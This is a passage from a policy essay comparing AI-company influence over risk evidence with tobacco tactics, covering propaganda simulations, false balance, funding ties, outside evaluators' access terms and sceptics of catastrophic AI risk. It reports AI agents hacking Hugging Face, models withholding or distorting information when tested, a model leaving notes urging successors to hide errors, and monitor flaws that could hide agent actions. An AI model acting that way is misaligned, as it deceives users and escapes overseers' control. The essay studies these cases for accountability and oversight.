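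The example also depends on the 20 unselected studies being new. If they came from the original 100, some would be among the 17 the propagandist had already sent. A policymaker who noticed the duplicates and counted each study once would reach a belief of about 72 per cent. In the simulation, policymakers count duplicates twice, which Weatherall and colleagues defend as a realistic picture of how repetition persuades. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the overall pattern remained.

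A policymaker who knew how the propagandist chose the studies could not be fooled in this way. If the measure worked only 40 per cent of the time, about 63 of the 100 studies would have come out against it. A policymaker who knew that scientists had run 100 studies, and that the propagandist was forwarding every unfavourable one, could therefore infer from receiving only 17 that the measure works. A public register that lists studies before anyone knows their results is valuable for this reason.

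### When the propagandist wins

The simulations were similarly sensitive to study size. Policymakers were also harder to mislead when the new treatment was much better than the old one, and when they listened to a larger share of the scientists. But adding scientists often made policymakers easier to mislead if each policymaker still listened to the same number, because the extra scientists produced more flukes for the propagandist to pass on.

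In Weatherall and colleagues' model, the scientists multiply the policymaker's belief in each round, on average, by a number greater than one, and the propagandist multiplies it by a number less than one. If the product of the two numbers is below one, a longer scientific debate pushes the policymaker further from the truth. Earlier work with similar models had found that slow debate can help scientists by stopping them from settling too soon on a wrong answer, but the same delay can harm the public when a propagandist is at work.

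A company can also run its own studies and publish only the ones it likes, which the paper calls biased production. This works best when each study is as small as possible. If the company ran 1,000 single-trial studies of the measure in the example, it could publish about 400 failures and no successes. Selective sharing is often the better choice, though, because other people pay for the research and their names aren't associated with industry money. Universities make this easier when they reward scientists for publishing many small studies. The paper therefore recommends giving more credit and funding to a few large studies, or having scientists pool small studies before they publish.

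The simulation shows that selective sharing could have worked even on officials who weighed every result they received. It cannot show that selective sharing caused the delay over tobacco, and the case for that still rests on the historical documents.

### Funding scientists who already agree

A company can also change what honest scientists produce. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) examines drugs that doctors once prescribed widely to prevent heart attacks by suppressing irregular heartbeats. Researchers disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard, which warned that the drugs could endanger some patients, counted deaths, and that took years. Joel Morganroth and other enthusiasts counted irregular heartbeats, which took only days or weeks.

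Drug companies funded the researchers who counted heartbeats. When one of them, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Those who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and advised the US drug regulator, and their method became standard even among scientists who took no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Estimates of the deaths the drugs caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

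Morganroth held the same views before any company paid him, so the money did not corrupt his judgement. Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. It requires scientists who disagree about methods, a funder who can choose among them, and a profession that rewards output. The heart drugs are an imperfect example, because counting heartbeats was also much cheaper than waiting for deaths and might have spread anyway.

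Holman and Bruner tested the idea in a simulation of 20 scientists whose methods differed in how well they made a harmful drug look. A company paid for extra trials by those whose methods flattered the drug. From time to time a scientist left, and the newcomer copied the method of a remaining one, with

chance of copying a scientist = that scientist's trials ÷ all trials by the remaining scientists

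If the 19 remaining scientists each run 75 trials, each has a one in 19 chance of training the newcomer. Funding for 100 more trials raises one scientist's chance to more than one in nine. Over many departures, this advantage made the group much less likely to settle on the truth, even though no scientist in the simulation responded to money. When everyone used the same method, the company had nothing to select between, so it had no effect.

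Public funding made things worse if it went to the most productive scientists, because company money had already made some of them productive. Public funding helped only if the agency ignored company-funded work when it judged applicants.

The simulated company knew in advance how each scientist's method would perform, which no real funder does. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) removed this assumption and let the company learn by trial and error which of 100 scientists suited it. The company could still prevent agreement on the truth, and did so more easily when the scientists' methods varied more. A second funder that chose scientists at random largely counteracted the company, but this funder could pay for as many scientists as the company could. Few public agencies could match a rich industry's funding.

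Reviews of medical research fit this account. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto note that company-sponsored trials favour the sponsor more often than independent trials do, yet score at least as well on standard checks of quality. Fraud therefore probably doesn't explain most of the difference. But the same pattern would appear if companies left unfavourable trials unpublished, so the reviews do not establish that industrial selection is the cause.

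The choice of research topic can also mislead policymakers, even when the methods are sound. The tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound work linked asbestos to lung cancer, because another cause of the disease drew attention away from cigarettes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) raises a similar concern that many studies of online misinformation examine what users can do, such as labelling false posts, which encourages the view that users are responsible for the problem.

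### Balanced news coverage

Journalists can mislead in a similar way without meaning to. In a further simulation, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who passed on one study from each side in each round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, because the favourable studies were stronger on average, but much more slowly than when the reporter passed on every study. This kind of reporting never did better than passing on two studies at random.

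Experiments have tested how readers respond to false balance, which *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* defines as presenting opposing sides as if their views had comparable standing as knowledge. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed about 400 Americans how a panel of economists had voted on a single statement, such as that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules. On that statement, 93 per cent of the economists agreed and 2 per cent disagreed. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the votes, and were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

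The effect was modest, but this was a hard test because the exact percentages were on the same screen as the comments. The comments made little difference when the panel really was divided.

In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement even when presented alongside the consensus view. Reminding readers of the wider consensus reduced the weight they gave the contrarians, according to Northwestern University (2022).

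Other remedies have had mixed results. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, had 887 people, mostly students, watch a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. The debate made viewers less willing to be vaccinated, and the drop was not detectably smaller when five supporters of the vaccine faced one opponent than when three faced three. Warning viewers beforehand about false balance reduced the drop slightly.

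Han, Snook and Day (2026), in *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, found that a warning about false balance had minimal effect. Their 307 participants read that nearly 90 per cent of experts consider body language an unreliable sign of lying, but balanced comments still lowered both the agreement they perceived among experts and their support for policies based on that agreement. This result may be compatible with that of Schmid and colleagues, who measured viewers' own attitudes to a vaccine, whereas Han and colleagues measured what readers thought the experts believed.

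Changing how much people think scientists agree may do little to change their political views. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment in which some of 755 Americans saw a misleading petition of scientists who denied that people cause climate change. On average, those who saw it estimated that 63 per cent of climate scientists agreed that people cause it, compared with 72 per cent in the control group. Their average score for supporting action was only about 4 per cent lower.

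### Evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe

In these simulations, scientists can repeat a trial and count the successes, which is impossible for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. The evidence about that risk consists of arguments, forecasts, comparisons with other technologies and tests of existing models, and people disagree about how much any of it should change estimates of the risk. The figures in the worked example therefore do not apply to AI catastrophe.

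In the simulations, scientists also usually discover the truth against which error is measured. The heart drugs fell out of favour because researchers eventually counted deaths, but a correction that waited for human extinction would come too late. More research on AI may improve people's judgement, but the network model does not show that it will lead experts to agree.

Some evidence about AI risk can be selected in this way. A laboratory can test whether a model deceives its users thousands of times and count the results. Tests with few runs will produce some misleading results by chance, and anyone can circulate only the convenient ones. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from such results is harder, and larger tests cannot settle it.

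The central point about selective sharing still holds, because it doesn't depend on trials. Any collection of true reports can mislead a reader who doesn't know how they were chosen. This is as true of reassuring tests circulated by a company as of frightening ones circulated by a campaign group or a company that gains from alarm. Policymakers should ask how many tests each organization ran or looked at, and what the results were for the tests it didn't circulate.

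Industrial selection also applies to AI research, and may be stronger there. No study can use an actual AI catastrophe as its outcome, so every study must measure a substitute, as the heart researchers did when they counted irregular heartbeats. Honest researchers will disagree about which substitute is best, and a funder can back those whose choice suits its interests. That funder may well be a technology company. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for one of the largest technology companies or taken its money.

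The experiments on false balance apply least well to the debate about AI risk, because they concern questions on which experts largely agree. Giving both sides equal space does not misrepresent expert opinion if experts are evenly divided.

Companies seem to make little use of selective sharing in their public comments to AI regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on proposed rules, found that civil society groups cited two to three times as much evidence as businesses, and more of every type. Businesses mostly cited websites. According to the study, the danger comes from a few organisations that repeatedly submit their own research. However, companies can also present favourable studies to officials in private meetings.

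## Company control over AI research, access and expertise

Sharing evidence selectively gives the most power to those who can see more of it than their audience can. Cigarette makers had to pay universities for much of the research they circulated, while an AI laboratory already has the model and the records of its behavior in training.

### Computing power, salaries and grants

Universities write most papers on AI but build almost none of the largest models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (*Science*, 2023) that companies built 11 per cent of the largest models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one company author grew much less, from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to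 about 70 per cent in 2020.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that companies' share of the computing power in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025.

The cost of training frontier models limits which questions academics can answer. To find out whether some step in training makes a frontier model deceptive, researchers would have to train the model twice, changing only that step, which no university can afford. They can instead run the experiment on a small model and hope the result holds for larger ones, test the finished model from outside, or ask an AI company for access. Models with published weights help because anyone can examine them, but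 they seldom come with full training records.

Companies also pay academics directly. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes company-sponsored doctorates, joint grant programmes and joint appointments in which scholars draw a high company salary while publishing under a university's name. Readers who see only the university's name on a paper may not realise that a company pays its author.

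The best-known count of such ties is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which examined the funding of tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding it could trace, 77 (52 per cent) had received money directly from a large technology company. Including past employment and support at any stage of a career raised the figure to 84 per cent. Among the 33 who had published on ethics or fairness, it was 97 per cent.

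Those percentages exclude nearly half of the faculty because their funding was unknown. If none of those people had ties to industry, the 84 per cent would fall to 47. A student internship also counts the same as a large grant, and the figures cannot show whether the money changed anyone's work. Abdalla and Abdalla argue, by analogy with the tobacco industry, that funding can change academics' work because it lets companies look responsible, influence universities' decisions and research plans, and find receptive academics. Finding such academics is the first step in industrial selection.

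Large technology companies also sponsor the main conferences on the harms of AI and employ some of the organisers. One such conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency, nevertheless published *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which criticises that sponsorship. The money could still affect which subjects researchers study.

It is also unclear which way company money would push research on catastrophic risk, because firms that dismiss the danger have reason to support work on other subjects, while firms that warn about it have reason to support work that takes it seriously. None of the counts distinguishes between these two kinds of support.

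### How private data can skew published findings

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and three co-authors argue that technology companies have an advantage that tobacco and oil companies lacked. Technology products record what users do, so the companies come across evidence of harm in the ordinary course of business. Confidentiality agreements keep their scientists from discussing it, and the company decides what to publish. Most of the paper's examples come from social media, where companies have had longer to build up a record.

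Outsiders seldom know what else a company tried before it published a success. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several accounts at once. The bans came during a 2020 surge in hate speech that later subsided on other platforms too, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no study in which Facebook reported an intervention that failed.

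The standard of proof can also differ between benefits and harms. In one study of well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a benefit if chance alone would produce so large a result less than 10 per cent of the time (p < 0.1). A study of the 2020 US election by Meta and academics found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent, with a p-value of 0.015. The p-value rose to 0.076 after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, and they reported no significant effect. The correction was good practice, since testing many outcomes produces more flukes, but the corrected result would still have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

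Registering a study in advance does not fully solve the problem. During that election research, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content and did not disclose them when the first papers appeared. The measures reduced the amount of harmful content on the platform while the academics were measuring its effects.

The academics in that project also needed Meta's approval for their experimental designs, and the independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". In a newer collaboration on teenagers' well-being, Meta supplies data but forbids the researchers to ask which posts the teenagers saw, although its internal research had linked harm to particular kinds of post.

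Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that collaboration yields data nobody could otherwise obtain, and they do not accuse the academics of misconduct. Their proposals include stricter disclosure by authors, reviewers and editors, and less preference for companies' large experiments over smaller independent studies.

The argument also applies to tests of frontier models, except that outsiders can question a released chatbot themselves. They could never see every user's feed on a social network. Outsiders can't question an unreleased model, however, and a laboratory that reports finding no dangerous abilities in one may not have tried hard enough to draw them out.

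### Confidentiality and dismissal

Until May 2024, OpenAI could punish employees who told the public what the company left out. Its contracts contained clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company take back their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Altman said OpenAI had removed the clauses so that staff could raise concerns.

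The following month, current and former employees published an open letter asking AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company. They also asked the companies to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and not to retaliate against people who spoke publicly. Most of the current employees who signed withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*.

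California has since made some of the letter's proposals law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. As passed, the law does not extend this protection to staff who talk to journalists or outside researchers.

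OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could escape human control. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, without giving details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three deny breaking the rules and say the dismissals frightened their former colleagues.

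Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because the evidence is in internal messages that only OpenAI can release. Either way, the dismissals could deter other employees, because a person who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong will find it safest to say little to any evaluator.

A company can also discourage unwelcome research without forbidding it. In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Landymore summarises a *Wired* report that at least two members of OpenAI's economics team left over the company's reluctance to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was turning into a propaganda arm. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, then told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research.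 The dispute concerned jobs and growth, so it is only indirect evidence about research on catastrophic risks.

### The terms for outside evaluators

AI companies have hired outside testers for years, usually to examine a model briefly before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it includes testers' findings in its own reports "where possible and relevant", which lets OpenAI decide what to include.

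The Hugging Face hack increased the pressure for stronger measures. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to stay two days but spent six there over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. METR states in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

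According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators stood by their findings but acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this had affected their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to be careful, even if it takes no money and no company threatens it.

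In September 2026 Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Altman promised them "employee-like access". On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two anonymous sources cited by Reuters. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports. Both companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. That concern is reasonable, but some trade secrets, such as details of how a company trained a model, can also be evidence that the model is dangerous.

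Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work with other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify this. According to the same article, Anthropic expects such evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

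Anthropic gives METR better terms than any other evaluator. The company plans three tiers of access, and organisations in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing what Anthropic says about biological and chemical weapons, is in that tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their makers, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for models' attempts to undermine their own training or controls. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others.

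Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests would catch deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides each request for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give the unredacted report to a board safety committee at OpenAI's parent foundation.

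METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, makes tools for examining how models work internally. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its work resembles technical help more than an audit.

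OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before evaluators made them public. Such delays are normal for security flaws that criminals could exploit, but they are less justified when evaluators find that a company took a risk it should not have taken.

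| Evaluator | What the company may redact | What the evaluator may not publish freely |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anything, since Anthropic must approve the report | The whole report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Anything learned from staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
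| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Any result about a model used only inside OpenAI |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in the table. A laboratory often uses its strongest models internally before it sells them, and an agent with access to the laboratory's code and computers can do things that a customer's chatbot cannot. Transluce may find a problem with such a model and be unable to tell anyone except OpenAI and the committee.

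In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messaging system and only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator; the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

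These terms are still better than some that evaluators accepted earlier in the year. METR and Redwood spent three weeks in July and August looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators did not verify this.

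### Whom journalists quote

Most people learn about AI research from journalists, who rely heavily on company sources. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined 760 articles from eight months of British coverage of AI. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement, and 33 per cent of the sources worked in industry, almost twice the share from universities.

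Birhane and colleagues cite two other counts of who is quoted. Across 1,000 articles on AI, people from companies were by far the most quoted, and no one from civil society was among the top 25. In the *New York Times*, representatives of technology companies supplied 67 per cent of quotations and civil society representatives 6 per cent. Reporters also tended to describe people from industry as experts and people from civil society as sceptics, which suggests to readers that only those from industry know the subject.

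Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because companies make most of the news about AI and only they can answer many questions about their products. The shares also don't measure which views the companies expressed, so Andreessen's dismissal of extinction risk and Amodei's warnings would both count as company quotations. The counts do show that readers hear mostly from people with a financial stake, even when the people quoted disagree about the danger.

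### Damaging findings the laboratories published themselves

The strongest evidence against the tobacco comparison is that AI laboratories publish results that make their own products look dangerous. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo tested whether models would deliberately withhold or distort information relevant to a task. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13 per cent of tests. Further training reduced this to 0.4 per cent, but OpenAI reported that rare, serious failures remained and that the models might have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested.

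OpenAI has also disclosed that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began leaving notes during training that advised its successors to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The cigarette companies did nothing comparable to this disclosure, or to the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's released models in August 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported that each company published the problems it found. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were less resistant to some attempts to bypass their safeguards.

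Evaluators who have seen the hidden material offer some further reassurance. METR studied the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report noted. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its own risk report.

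This record is evidence that the companies do not hide everything, but it is not evidence of how much they hold back. Outsiders might be unable to tell a laboratory that published every bad result from one that published a tenth of them. The o3 study also included a remedy for the problem it reported, and a company will find that easier to publish than a danger it cannot fix. Publishing research does not guarantee that a company will be candid elsewhere, as was the case with Exxon and its climate forecasts. The laboratories' leaders have, though, discussed the danger publicly much more than Exxon's did.

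Outsiders cannot tell what is missing without a list of the tests each laboratory ran, the incidents it recorded and the studies it dropped. No evaluator's published terms provide for publishing such a list. Courts may obtain some of this information, as they obtained internal records from cigarette makers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. If the case goes forward, the state can demand internal records that OpenAI's evaluators have no right to see.

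## Doubt about catastrophic AI risk and demands for more evidence

Until a court obtains such records from AI companies, outsiders can judge doubts about catastrophic risk only by what people say in public. Much of this doubt is sincere, and some of it may be right. In 2018 Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research group, warned that some of it might also come to serve companies' interests, as doubt about smoking had served tobacco companies.

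Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a question better, from politicised scepticism, which is voiced in public for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. The two differ only in purpose, so one statement can be both, and politicised scepticism can still be correct. Baum was writing about superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans, and he accepted that it might never be built or might prove harmless.

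### Baum's warning

Baum thought doubt about superintelligence could become part of a campaign like the tobacco industry's, though he did not say it would. Large companies were developing AI and might come to fear regulation that cut their profits. They would also find plenty of sincere doubt to exploit. The field had been through "AI winters", periods when grand promises failed and funders withdrew, and researchers who remembered them had reason to play down new promises. The question would also be hard to settle, because nobody has a theory of intelligence comparable to the fairly simple physics behind climate forecasts, and testing a superintelligence might itself be dangerous.

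AI companies would have two advantages that cigarette makers lacked. Many of the experts best placed to judge the danger are also creating it, which Baum compared to having tobacco agronomists study cancer. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks where people get their news.

In 2018 Baum found little politicised scepticism about AI risk. Sceptics ran no advertising campaigns and mostly argued politely in journals. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had printed a comparison of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, but Etzioni apologised. A survey of 45 projects to build AI with general intelligence had found only two that dismissed the risk. Baum wrote in his institute's *October Newsletter* that there were small hints of politicised scepticism and potential for much more if regulation became a serious prospect.

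His second paper that year, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018), deals with false claims. Some were already plainly false, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AI with general intelligence. But in most disputes about superintelligence, one side must be wrong and nobody yet knows which. Baum also describes experiments in which people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but still named the chemicals as the cause when they retold the story. Baum concludes that preventing false beliefs is easier than removing them.

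### Advertising, money and attacks since 2018

Regulation is now a serious prospect, and all three of the signs Baum looked for have appeared in some form. Since August 2025, investors and executives, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have put more than $100 million into a network of campaign groups called Leading the Future. In its advertising, the network mostly calls for a single set of national rules and talks about jobs and competition with China, and it seldom disputes that AI could cause a catastrophe. The advertising therefore resembles the oil industry's arguments for delay more than the cigarette makers' denials.

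There is no public evidence that AI companies have paid scientists to dispute catastrophic risk. But cigarette makers did this with the risks of smoking, and their programme became fully public only decades later, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

Attacks on people who warn of catastrophe have become harsher. Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay that concern about AI risk had become a cult. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he listed existential risk among the ideas he considered harmful, under the heading "The Enemy".

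### Sceptics with a commercial stake

Andreessen bases his charge of a category error on the claim that AI is mathematics and code, which people build, own and control. He argues that living things want to survive because evolution shaped them to, and that a program has no such history. This is a reasonable objection to stories in which machines wake up and rebel. It is a weaker objection to the worry about losing control of AI, because that worry requires only that training give a system an objective its makers did not intend, as happened with the boat-racing program.

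Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, objects mainly to the effects of the warnings. He said in January 2026 that talk of doom was frightening people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Even if that is true, it does not show that the danger is small. Nvidia also stands to gain from this investment, which would buy many of its chips.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He argues that language models lack a working understanding of the physical world because they learn from text. In 2024 he said that engineers needed some idea of how to build a machine smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control machines smarter than people. He expects engineers to build limits into such machines as they design them, much as they made jet engines reliable. Rules restricting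 the publication of model weights would have hurt Meta, which was then giving its models away. LeCun has since founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he now also has a commercial interest in the view that language models are limited.

LeCun's doubts about language models have held up poorly in mathematics and software. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026. Williams also cites a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within three years. AI reached that standard in July 2025. These results make a policy of waiting for more capable machines hard to defend, though they don't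 show that AI can run a factory or would escape control.

Williams doubts that AI will soon automate its own development and remake the world within a few years. But he concedes that the arguments for doubt are mostly about speed and scale, that none is decisive, and that governments should take account of the chance that sceptics like him are wrong.

### The academic case

The most influential academic sceptics are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, although Narayanan rejects the label. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but did not behave like a separate species. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI's large effects would take decades because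 so much has to happen before a new ability is put to use. He also called threats to humanity's existence a valid concern and said he was glad that people were studying them.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) that this argument about slow adoption does not cover misuse. An attacker does not have to wait for hospitals and offices to reorganise. The risk then depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and they became mainly a tool of defence. For biological weapons, the essay recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach resilience and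 prefer it to restricting models, because published models trail the best private ones by only a few months and a restriction would soon stop working.

Resilience is a weaker answer to loss of control, because screening DNA orders does little to stop an AI agent already inside its developer's computers. Resilience also depends on governments doing patient, coordinated work, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the United States does badly.

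Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues more optimistically that an AI that could design a deadly virus could also design vaccines, and that AI might help with asteroids or the collapse of food supplies. But these benefits might not arrive in time, since releasing a virus may take less time than making and distributing a vaccine. The essay still supports independent testing and approval of the most powerful systems, which is more than many companies accept.

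### The dispute over evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for rules based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren had told him there was little scientific evidence of such harm. That December Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should keep their existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

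Suppose someone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a working weapon with a search engine and a 3 in 10,000 chance with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is the difference, 2 in 10,000. Measuring risk this way avoids blaming AI for dangers that exist without it. But nobody can measure the marginal risk of a model that does not exist yet, so a government that waits for the measurement cannot act until someone has built the model.

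Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of evidence can be used to delay action. The available evidence is skewed towards dangers that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster, and that record made it easier to dismiss warnings before the tenth launch. Companies also have reason not to write down the dangers they notice, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court.

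The paper prints extracts from the Lofgren letter, a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 article against action on climate change, for readers to match to their sources. The extracts sound alike, but the evidence that smoking kills was far stronger in 1965 than the evidence of catastrophic AI risk was in 2024, so the same words could be evasive about tobacco and reasonable about AI.

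The other example in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is a 2024 article in which 17 researchers, including Narayanan, asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. According to the paper, five of the 17 had commercial ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. The article's website later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations.

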